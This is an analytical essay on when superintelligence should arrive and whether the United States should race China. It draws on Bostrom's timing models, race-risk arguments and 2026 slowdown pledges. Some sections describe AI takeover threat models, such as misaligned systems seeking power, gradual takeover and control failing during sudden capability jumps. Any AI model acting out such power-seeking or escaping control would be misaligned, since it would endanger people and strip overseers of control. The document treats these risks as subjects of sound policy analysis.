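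A fixed pause makes poor use of what researchers learn during it. In another model, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and that researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. Repeated passes lead to an earlier launch, and failures delay it. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average launch risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Bostrom counts both as improvements, since the time saved in the second scenario is worth more to people alive today than the safety lost. He notes that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

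### Counting future generations

Bostrom himself gave the classic reply to this kind of impatience in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. On an impersonal view, extinction would destroy a future that could last for billions of years, while a delay of a few years would lose only a tiny fraction of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If the future lasts a billion years at constant value, for example, 1% of it is 10 million years.

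The impersonal view still gives a reason to launch eventually, because something else might destroy humanity first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that weighs this background risk against the risk of the launch. Binder assumes that a successful launch secures humanity's future, and asks which date gives the best chance of getting there. It pays to wait as long as the chance of a successful launch is growing, in proportion to its present size, faster than the yearly background risk of extinction. If that background hazard is *λ* and the launch risk falls at a rate *r*, the time to launch is when the risk reaches

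*x*\* = *λ* / (*λ* + *r*)

This is Bostrom's formula with *m*₁ set to zero and *λ* in place of *m*₀. In this form, nearly all of the disagreement between the two views about timing is over whether the hazard should be the rate at which individuals die or the rate at which humanity might die out.

Suppose the launch risk is 10% today and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. With a background death rate of 2.5% a year, Binder's formula gives a threshold of 0.025/0.125 = 20%, and Bostrom's gives 19%. The launch risk is already below both, so launching at once is best. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year instead, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%, and the launch risk takes ln(10.1)/0.1 ≈ 23 years to fall that far.

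| | Launch at once | Wait 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that humanity survives both hazards | 90% | 96.7% |
| Share of people alive today who live to see the launch | 100% | 56% |
| Average remaining life of people alive today | 1,260 years | 795 years |

Waiting gives humanity a better chance of a long future, but 44% of the people now alive would die before the launch. People can disagree about whether to wait without either side being wrong about these facts.

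The impersonal case for waiting depends on a low background risk. If the launch risk is 10%, waiting loses its advantage once the background extinction risk reaches about 1.1% a year, or roughly a two-in-three chance of extinction within a century. Anyone who thinks the risk is higher than that should want an immediate launch, even for the sake of future generations. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would not count toward the background risk unless it also prevented recovery, though it would matter a great deal to the people alive then.

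Early arrival might have a small impersonal value even apart from these risks, since progress made a year sooner seems to give humanity an extra year of its benefits. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* shows that this depends on how humanity ends. If the end comes at a fixed date, as it might with an astronomical disaster, faster progress means more time at a high level of development. But if progress itself leads to the end, for example through a technology that inevitably destroys its inventors, moving everything forward by a year also brings extinction forward, and humanity loses a year of existence. Ord thinks too little is known about which case applies for the standard argument to be secure.

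Even a small concern for future people considerably delays the launch dates in Bostrom's model. The reader who rebuilt the model asked how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. At a starting risk of 20% and 10% yearly progress, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the launch risk falls from about 19% to 6%. Most people would probably give up the last tenth of a thousand-year life for later generations, although they might refuse to give up a tenth of the years they can expect now.

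### Other objections

Medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would make people less likely to die while waiting. If doctors could foresee a 90% drop in the rate of age-related decline within five years, he writes, a 50-year delay would carry no more risk of death than a wait of less than ten years does now. He also models a fall in mortality, but he never estimates how likely one is. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called this a glaring omission, because the main tables in effect assume that no such advance will come.

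The objection has force, but only a large advance in longevity would change the example above. With a launch risk of 10% falling at 10% a year, average remaining life would have to rise from 40 years to about 84 before any wait became worthwhile for people alive today. If the death rate fell by 90% immediately, the best wait would be about 17 years, much closer to the 23 years that is best on the impersonal view. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason for any pause to come late. Readers also suggested cryonics, which means freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom thought existing methods had a decent chance of preserving people well enough, but noted that hardly anyone signs up. He added that if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively, a much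 slower pace would be better on the person-affecting view.

Other critics think he has misjudged what existing people want. In the same discussion, the researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to live happily, and want the world to continue and to be one they can understand. A count of life-years leaves these wishes out. Bostrom answered that he was examining one part of a more complicated morality. He also thinks concern for relatives may roughly cancel out, since people who would wait for their children's sake might hurry for their parents' sake. This answers only part of the objection, because no similar wish for haste offsets the wish for humanity to continue.

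The surgery comparison also leaves out consent, since a patient accepts a risk for himself, while whoever launches superintelligence accepts it for everyone. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that launching it should require the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent at all. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, a government could raise its citizens' life expectancy by doing something most of them would refuse. Bostrom's reply to Kulveit partly addresses this by arguing that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision without settling who should make it.

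### From early arrival to racing

Bostrom's argument is about when superintelligence arrives, while racing is mainly about who builds it. If a Chinese system were just as safe and its benefits reached everyone, someone who only wanted an early launch would have no reason to prefer an American one. Racing helps that person to the extent that it makes superintelligence arrive sooner without adding too much danger.

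The simulation of the contest between the United States and China doesn't count the losses from delay, but it can be adjusted to give a sense of their size. In its early scenario, an unhurried Chinese system arrives about five years later than an American one built in a race. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, about 12% of the people now alive would die in that time. On a person-affecting view, dying just before a 1,400-year life becomes available is nearly as great a loss as dying in a catastrophe, so the mean for not racing should fall by 12%, from 0.722 to about 0.64. This increases the advantage of racing from 0.03 to 0.12. Racing then loses its advantage only if it adds more than about 13 percentage points to each country's risk of catastrophe, compared with about 3.6 points before the adjustment.

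On an impersonal view, the five-year delay loses almost no value, so the original means still apply. Racing would then have the lower expected value if each year of delay raised the expected value of the Chinese future by as little as 0.9%. The amount of danger a race can add and still be worthwhile therefore depends heavily on the value placed on early arrival.

Governments may be less willing to wait than people concerned with humanity's survival would like. Binder observed that most actors care more about their own survival than about humanity's, and so accept larger risks. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would use that figure in the formula. In the example with a 10% launch risk, it would wait about one year, compared with 23 years under the impersonal view. Hostility between rivals increases the danger each perceives, and so the risk each will accept.

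The second half of Bostrom's strategy, a pause before deployment, fits badly with a race, because a developer can pause only if nobody else is about to deploy. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader "burning" its lead on extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months at most and does not know who holds it. In his example, a 16-month pause would cut the risk at launch from 20% to about 10%, while roughly 3% of people would die during the wait. A race too close to allow the pause would avoid those deaths but add almost ten percentage points of risk, which is a worse outcome even if only people now alive count.

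Bostrom is also wary of attempts to impose a pause. A pause that came too early could discredit later calls for restraint, and one that exempted national security could push the work into military programs. Chips and methods might keep improving during a ban, making progress more sudden afterward, or the ban might become permanent. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom fears that it will encourage people who are already racing, and names Amodei as a reader who might take it as a reason to press on. Those readers would have to overlook Bostrom's proposal that the United States and China, if they are level when dangerous systems are close, could both suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centers are idle.

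## The case against racing

Bostrom's plan to pause before deployment works only if the leader can stop without losing its lead. Opponents of racing argue that a race makes this impossible and creates other dangers, so even the likely winner would do better to avoid it.

They argue from the racers' own premises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum address the claim that racing serves a nation's self-interest, which is easier to defend than the claim that it benefits the world. It rests on four assumptions:

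- Developers can build AGI soon.
- A country that alone controls AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
- Other countries' security and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is racing already, or probably will.

They grant all four at first but later question whether the winner could dominate and whether rivals are bound to race. Katzke and Futerman assume only that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their own survival first. They conclude that anyone who accepts both assumptions has good reason to fear a race.

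### Five dangers

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, a threshold well below extinction. They list five kinds of catastrophe. The last column, which is not theirs, shows what a racer would say about each.

| Danger | How it would happen | Does it remain if only China builds AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by misaligned AGI | Systems with the wrong goals seek power and resources | Yes |
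| Misuse of aligned AGI | Whoever controls it uses it to dominate others | Yes, with Chinese leaders in control |
| Preventive war | A state attacks to stop a rival from getting AGI | Yes, with the United States as the possible attacker |
| Accumulated disruption | Rapid changes weaken societies until they collapse | Yes, though perhaps more slowly |
| Gradual takeover | Competition leads people to hand more and more power to obedient systems | Yes, since commercial competition also drives it |

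These dangers depend on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the others. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Solving the alignment problem would remove only the danger of takeover by misaligned systems, leaving about a 19% chance of at least one of the other four. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that some of the dangers may be negatively correlated, since a system that reliably obeys is also more useful to a tyrant. That would slightly raise the chance of at least one, up to 25% if no two could occur together. Each danger can also return later, because a state that aligned its first AGI would still have to align more powerful successors.

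But only part of this total counts against racing, because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge, most of the risks are also present when only the adversary races. If American racing raised each risk from 5% to 7%, the total would rise from 22.6% to 30.4%, and only the extra 7.8 points would count against racing. That could still be enough to cancel racing's advantage, which disappears in the simulation at about 3.6 extra points for each country. The two figures are not quite comparable, however, since humanity could recover from many events that kill 100 million people.

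### Preventive war

If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear forces, that country could no longer deter an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that a government that saw a rival nearing this capability might attack the rival's data centers and chip factories first. It could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, and hope that the war would stay limited. Advocates of racing have publicly given rivals a motive for such an attack. In *Situational Awareness*, which officials in Beijing can also read, Aschenbrenner imagines millions of mouse-sized drones sabotaging an adversary's nuclear forces.

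Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- **The rival does not understand what superintelligence could do.** In that case, they say, the United States has no competitor to race against.
- **The United States hides its progress.** A project of this size would need too much electricity, too many chips and too many people to stay secret, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
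- **The rival expects to win.** The race must then be close, which leaves neither side any time to spare for safety.

Espionage creates a similar bind. If Chinese spies can copy American systems, the American lead disappears. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.

These three conditions do not cover every case. Aschenbrenner expected China to compete seriously once it recognized the importance of AGI, so the United States could have a reason to hurry even if its rival is unaware today. However, a visible crash program might be what alerts the rival. Ordinary deterrence could also keep the peace, because an attacker would still face American nuclear weapons. Suppose Chinese leaders saw a 30% chance that an American project would end in their subjugation, and thought a strike would cut that to 15%. If they considered nuclear war as bad as subjugation, they would strike only if they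 thought the chance of escalation to nuclear war was below about 15%.

The evidence on how governments would behave is thin. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, but players in a game don't face the consequences of a real war. Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American research organization, analyzed three scenarios in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* and found the probability of war low in absolute terms. They thought a state more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, which would make the winner of the race the more likely aggressor. Somewhat reassuringly, the United States did not strike Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s to keep a rival from catching up, as Mateusz, a writer for the research group Convergence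 Analysis, points out.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also gives reasons to doubt that an AI race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing centers. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI systems rapidly building better successors. An AI race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

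A leader could lower the risk by reassuring its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a policy in which the United States would decide not to threaten its adversaries' existence even if it had AI systems that could overwhelm them. The policy depends on its adversaries believing it, but even a modest increase in their confidence could be enough to keep them from attacking.

The simulation leaves out war, which could erase racing's advantage. If racing brought an extra 4% chance of a war that destroyed humanity's future, its mean would fall from 0.754 to 0.722, equal to the mean for not racing. If the war destroyed only half of the expected value, the threshold would be about 8%. Only the extra risk counts because not racing could also lead to war, as an American government that had stopped might be tempted to attack a Chinese project. If both Chinese futures are worth half of what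 the simulation assumes, the threshold for a ruinous war rises to about 40%.

### Nuclear accidents and misjudgments

A race could also lead to nuclear war without a deliberate decision to stop a rival's project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways this could happen. Swarms of autonomous weapons could do enough damage that the victim threatened force to stop them, even if they had crossed no obvious nuclear red line. Better surveillance could reveal the positions of warheads and submarines, which would push nuclear powers to react to ambiguous signs of attack. Militaries that relied on AI for their decisions would have less time to correct errors or calm a crisis. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments could each enter a war expecting to win.

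Supporters of racing can answer that armed forces would adopt these technologies anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that AI might also make decisions more reliable. Their argument against racing here is that a race leaves less time and trust for negotiating limits on such systems.

Sarah Kreps draws the opposite conclusion about time in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure what their rivals can do, and that a faster and more transparent race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed itself is the danger, because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, and a state that hopes to dominate its rivals has a strong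 reason to hide its progress.

### Losing control

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. They argue that the danger is greater, for two reasons, if superintelligence would give its builder a decisive military advantage, as racers assume. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it. And a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, since rivals would notice gradual progress in time to copy or obstruct it. Control is also most likely to fail during a sudden leap, because methods that worked on weaker systems may stop working before researchers can replace them.

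The point about severity is sound, but it applies equally to a Chinese system. The point about suddenness concerns the technology, because if abilities leap forward, they will leap for whoever gets there first, whether or not that developer rushed. An argument against racing also needs evidence that competition makes the leap more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a fuller account of how it might.

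One argument against racing uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays below the level of capability the developer knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, while tests and forecasts show how close the developer is to it. A developer that cannot stop for fear of losing the race gains little from a test showing that its next system would be too dangerous. Much of today's safety research consists of such tests, so racing makes the research less useful as well as leaving less time for it.

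A race can reduce both the time available for safety work and the share of effort devoted to it, and the two reductions multiply. Suppose that without a race, each generation of AI lasts a year before a better one replaces it, and a developer devotes a fifth of its effort to safety. Each generation then contributes the equivalent of 2.4 months of full-time safety work. If a race halves both the time and the share, this falls by three quarters, to 0.6 months.

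Supporters of racing reply, as Bostrom's case for a late pause also suggests, that safety research needs advanced systems, so slower development would slow safety work too. That is a good reason not to measure safety progress by time alone, but it does not justify moving quickly through each generation, because how much researchers can do with a system also depends on how long they have it. Faster AI also cannot do everything else that safety requires. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that passing laws, negotiating with China and deciding publicly how much power to give to AI all take time, and that a race encourages the secrecy that prevents public debate.

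Aschenbrenner's answer is for the United States to build a lead large enough that it can slow down at the critical moment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this would work, because it assumes that China would watch the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that Washington could then intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow its government without unacceptable harm. The plan also assumes that an American government would use its lead for safety, and they see little concern for alignment in the Trump administration's pursuit of dominance. Katzke and Futerman's account of war adds another difficulty, since the rival has the strongest motive to strike when the lead is long enough for caution. If the lead is short enough to keep the rival hopeful, there is no time for caution.

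### Power at home

Even a system that works as intended could destroy the democracy its builders meant to protect. Katzke and Futerman note that an advantage over foreign armies would also be an advantage over fellow citizens. The company, project leader or security officials in control of the system could carry out a coup far more easily, and democracy would depend on their goodwill. Developers might design the system to refuse unconstitutional orders, as a soldier should. But someone would have to decide which orders those are and make sure nobody could remove the restriction, and both would be hard to do well in a secret crash program.

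Supporters of racing can reply that a Chinese victory would give the same power to people who already face few checks. The comparison depends on how bad each result would be. If an American future is again worth 1 without a seizure of power and 0.2 with one, racing loses its advantage once the chance of a seizure exceeds about 15%, well below the 35% that the simulation's author estimated. If both Chinese futures are worth half what the author assumed, the threshold rises to about 70%. The danger of tyranny at home is therefore a much stronger argument against racing for people who think Chinese dominance would be tolerable than for those who fear it most.

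### Could the winner dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning the race would let a country dominate its rivals. They imagine AI progressing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29, so the winner would need a large lead. A rival could shrink that lead by stealing the leader's systems or sabotaging its data centers. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which factories may not be able to produce as quickly as AI improves. Very rapid self-improvement by AI systems could widen the lead, but it would also raise the chance of losing control of them, and a country cannot dominate others with a system it does not control.

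The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. An attacker could never rehearse the destruction of a rival's whole arsenal, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Mateusz adds that superior power did not let the United States impose its will in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq. Those wars show how hard it is to remake another society without unacceptable losses, but they are weaker evidence about whether a superintelligent system could disarm another country.

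This doubt is a reason to expect less harm from losing as well as less gain from winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce the payoff for a lone racer but overlook the effect on the loser, still giving 0 to the side that holds back alone. If the winner often fails to dominate, that side should get more than 0. If it gets more than 1, their payoff for a mutual race, holding back is the better choice even against a rival that races, and their case is stronger than they made it.

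The doubt also weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument. If no one can win a decisive advantage, a rival has less reason to attack and the people in charge of the system have less power at home. Opponents of racing can reply that racing for dominance is very dangerous if dominance is possible and has little point if it is not, but this leaves out the cases in between. An American lead that fell short of dominance might still improve the country's bargaining position without frightening China into war. Even if dominance is impossible, though, a race could lead to war. Karl Mueller of RAND warns in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a rival might attack to prevent a dominance that was never possible.

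### If the rival is certain to race

Supporters of racing can accept much of this and still argue that American restraint would not stop China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on whether a country should race if it is certain its opponent will race regardless. The payoffs they assign favor racing in that case, but they add that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would count against racing.

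The simulation's figure for not racing, 0.722, assumes that China slows down when the United States stops. If China kept up its hurried pace, with the same risks and the same kind of future as in a race, the figure would be 0.64, and racing's advantage would grow from 0.03 to 0.11. Opponents of racing therefore depend heavily on the claim that a country can influence its rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend that claim on two grounds. Racing gives a country's rivals a reason to race too, and may convince them that mutual restraint is impossible. A country that holds back can still seek agreements or threaten to sabotage a rival's project. They are unsure about sabotage because it could escalate into war.

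In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organizations associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all the talk of such a race. They also observe that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. This is evidence against certainty, which is all Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need to avoid their concession. It is weaker evidence that China would stay out of a race once superintelligence looked close, or would slow down if the United States did.

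Some precautions make sense whatever China does. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defenses against AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to the alignment problem, since no country gains if its rival loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

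Such help could reverse the simulation's result. Not racing would have the higher mean if American research cut the risk posed by an unhurried Chinese project from 15% to below about 11%. If China hurried anyway, the help would have to cut the risk posed by its project from 20% to below 6%.

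## The case for slowing down together

Advocates of joint restraint want the United States and China to slow down together, and would have the United States compete if China refused. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, describes the approach that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project prefer. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and convince China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development, going only as fast as it had to to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down.

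China has a reason to negotiate if the United States keeps the option of racing. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma, if the United States promised to hold back whatever China did, China would get 3 by holding back and 4 by racing, so it would race. If the United States holds back only while China does, racing gets China only 2, because both countries then race, and China does better by holding back. Readers of the simulation made this point to its author, and added that campaigning for a treaty doesn't commit anyone to stopping first. A government can keep building AI while it offers to stop on the same day as its rival. But this works only if the United States can tell whether China is holding back, and can find out before it falls too far behind.

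### One project for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, give a detailed plan for a highly secure institution, created by treaty, that alone may build advanced AI and that shares the benefits among its members. Everyone else would have to keep the computation used to train a model below a limit. The suggested limit is 10²⁴ floating point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic.

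Members would order cloud companies to block larger training runs. The companies could do this because they already track the size of their customers' jobs. Governments would check on one another, keep a directory of advanced chips, and refuse to sell chips or chip-making tools to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 100 organizations, and probably about 30, could then gather enough chips to train a leading model.

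The project would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and look for designs that people could understand and keep within known limits. It would move on to more capable systems only after proving the existing ones safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would be specialized scientific tools, such as tools for finding new medicines, which members could share at almost no cost. Companies everywhere could still build narrow systems for jobs such as reading medical scans. GPT-4 is now three years out of date as a starting point, and a treaty signed today would have to settle what happens to the far more capable models that companies already have.

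The proposal has drawbacks that its authors acknowledge. One institution might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, so they would also accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories. Some safety research could be dangerous if it leaked, because a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model would also make the largest models more powerful. Wide membership makes secrets harder to keep, so they would let every country join the moratorium but admit few people to the most sensitive work. They don't address political feasibility, except to suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national moratoriums and build a treaty from those.

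A monopoly would also let whoever controlled the system dominate everyone else in the world, the same problem that Katzke and Futerman see in a national project. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, expect such a monopoly to bring the most dangerous AI under democratic oversight, but some of the governments that would have to join are not democracies. Less centralized designs avoid this difficulty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites several, including a treaty that only caps computing power and a scheme for certifying that countries regulate their own developers properly.

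### How likely must agreement be?

The simulation gives the international project a 2% chance of catastrophe and a future worth 1 on average otherwise, so its mean is 0.98. The United States tries to persuade China to join instead of racing. If it fails, it stays out for good and China builds transformative AI alone, which is worth 0.722. With a 10% chance of success, the mean is

0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.722 ≈ 0.748

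This is slightly less than the 0.754 for racing. With a 20% chance, it rises to 0.774 and the attempt is better than racing. The author tried only these two figures, and the post's headline finding was that advocacy is worthwhile if its chance of success is at least 20%. The break-even is considerably lower:

(0.754 − 0.722) / (0.98 − 0.722) ≈ 12.4%

That is about one chance in eight. The correction matters because the skeptic in the post's imagined dialogue finds a 10% chance plausible but 20% too high. By the post's own numbers, that skeptic is close to indifferent.

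The result depends on the project being much safer than an American winner of a race, whose risk is 10%. The break-even would be 18% if the project's risk were also 10%, and 25% if it were 15%, the same as for an unhurried China.

It depends even more on what happens if the talks fail. The next table shows the break-even chance of success for four possibilities. The first column of figures uses the simulation's inputs. The second halves the value of both Chinese futures, to reflect the fear of a permanent dictatorship. The third restores those values but links the two countries' arrival dates, so that China finishes on average one year after the United States, with a standard deviation of one year. The United States then wins 84% of races, and racing is worth 0.821.

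| If the talks fail, the United States | Original inputs | Chinese futures worth half | Linked dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out for good | 12% | 39% | 38% |
| Races, with its one-year lead gone | 3% | 4% | 32% |
| Races, with half its lead gone | 1.5% | 2% | 17% |
| Races, with its lead intact | Any chance | Any chance | Any chance |

Someone who dreads a Chinese victory should be reluctant to try a treaty if its failure would leave the United States out of the race, but much more willing if the United States could then resume racing. In the first two columns, even losing the whole lead matters little, because each side has a nearly even chance of winning in the simulation. With linked dates, the lead is valuable, and the United States could lose much of it by waiting during talks while China keeps working.

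This is an argument about how to negotiate. Talks have no downside in this model if development continues, or if both countries pause at once. Lifland's plan to pause first might make an agreement more likely, but it risks some of the lead. With linked dates, a pause that used up half the lead would have to raise the chance of agreement by about 17 percentage points to be worthwhile, if talking alone had no chance of success. The required increase gets smaller as talking alone becomes more likely to work.

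None of these figures includes the harm from delay, although the author assumed that the project would take about 20 years longer than an American racer. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, 39% of people now alive would die in that time. On a person-affecting view, those deaths would cut the project's value from 0.98 to about 0.59, making it worse than racing even if China were certain to join. It would match racing only if the delay were about 10 years. The project's early medical tools might save some of those lives, but Hausenloy and colleagues also want it to wait as long as necessary for proof of safety, which could take more than 20 years.

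Delay does much less harm on an impersonal view. If something else has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, the break-even in the original simulation rises from about 12% to 15%. Whether an international project is worth pursuing therefore depends at least as much on whose interests count as on the chance that China would agree.

### Verification and secret cheating

Aschenbrenner expected states to cheat on any treaty, but Hausenloy and colleagues think governments could detect cheating by monitoring computing power, which is easier to track than ideas or data. Training a leading model takes many specialized chips, which few companies can make.

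They admit that this advantage may not last, because better methods let developers do more with less computing power. They propose lowering the limit over time, but this becomes harder the longer the project takes. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, the limit would have to fall about a millionfold in 20 years, from 10²⁴ operations to 10¹⁸. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip already on sale in 2023, can perform that many in less than an hour. A ban on large experiments would probably slow the discovery of better methods, but inspectors might still eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. A cheater could also spread one training run across many small sites.

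Hausenloy and colleagues' historical examples are less reassuring than they intend. They point out that the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and still kept its purpose secret, and conclude that an international laboratory could guard its work. If so, a government that broke the treaty might also be able to hide a large project. They also cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But countries had substitutes for those chemicals, and none could have dominated the others by secretly producing more of them.

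A treaty can be better than racing even if it sometimes fails. Suppose China signs, builds transformative AI in secret and finishes first. If this outcome is valued at 0.64, the same as any victory by a hurried China, the treaty has a higher expected value than racing as long as the chance of such cheating is below about 66%. The threshold is high because a treaty that holds is worth 0.98, while racing also leads to a victory by a hurried China 47% of the time.

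With linked dates, the threshold drops to 47%. If a Chinese victory were also as bad as extinction, it would drop to 27%. Strict verification therefore matters most to people who think the United States would probably win a race and that losing would be a disaster, which is roughly Aschenbrenner's view. These thresholds apply to a treaty already in force. They leave out the downsides of delay and don't show whether rivals would comply.

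### Pledges and delays in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a slower pace would be better for society but would require coordination. Amodei also wanted more time, but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement with rival governments.

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of democracies instead. Its members would share chips, coordinate their safety rules and deny chips to adversaries, making membership steadily more attractive. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs. Amodei hoped that the whole world would eventually join, but he also wanted the coalition to contain and outcompete repressive governments that refused. Hausenloy and colleagues would put similar pressure on countries that stayed out of their project. Unlike that project, Amodei's coalition would start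 without China, and Beijing could reasonably see it as a plan to win the race.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to create technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down and gain time, and warned that competition kept any company or country from doing so alone.

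Amodei followed with his own call for a slower pace in September. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed it the same day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed slowing down.

Later that month, Xi Jinping visited Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the two countries would set up a communication channel for AI incidents alongside their new dialogue. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such channels could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but they don't limit what either country may build. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that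 it could threaten humanity, as *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted.

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The promises are voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The Accord may therefore make development more careful without slowing the race.

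Anthropic went further on November 30, announcing that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

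The delay may erase much of Anthropic's lead over competitors, but it will hardly change when dangerous systems arrive. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. Their estimates are in the last column below. The other estimates are Lifland's medians and assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

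| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

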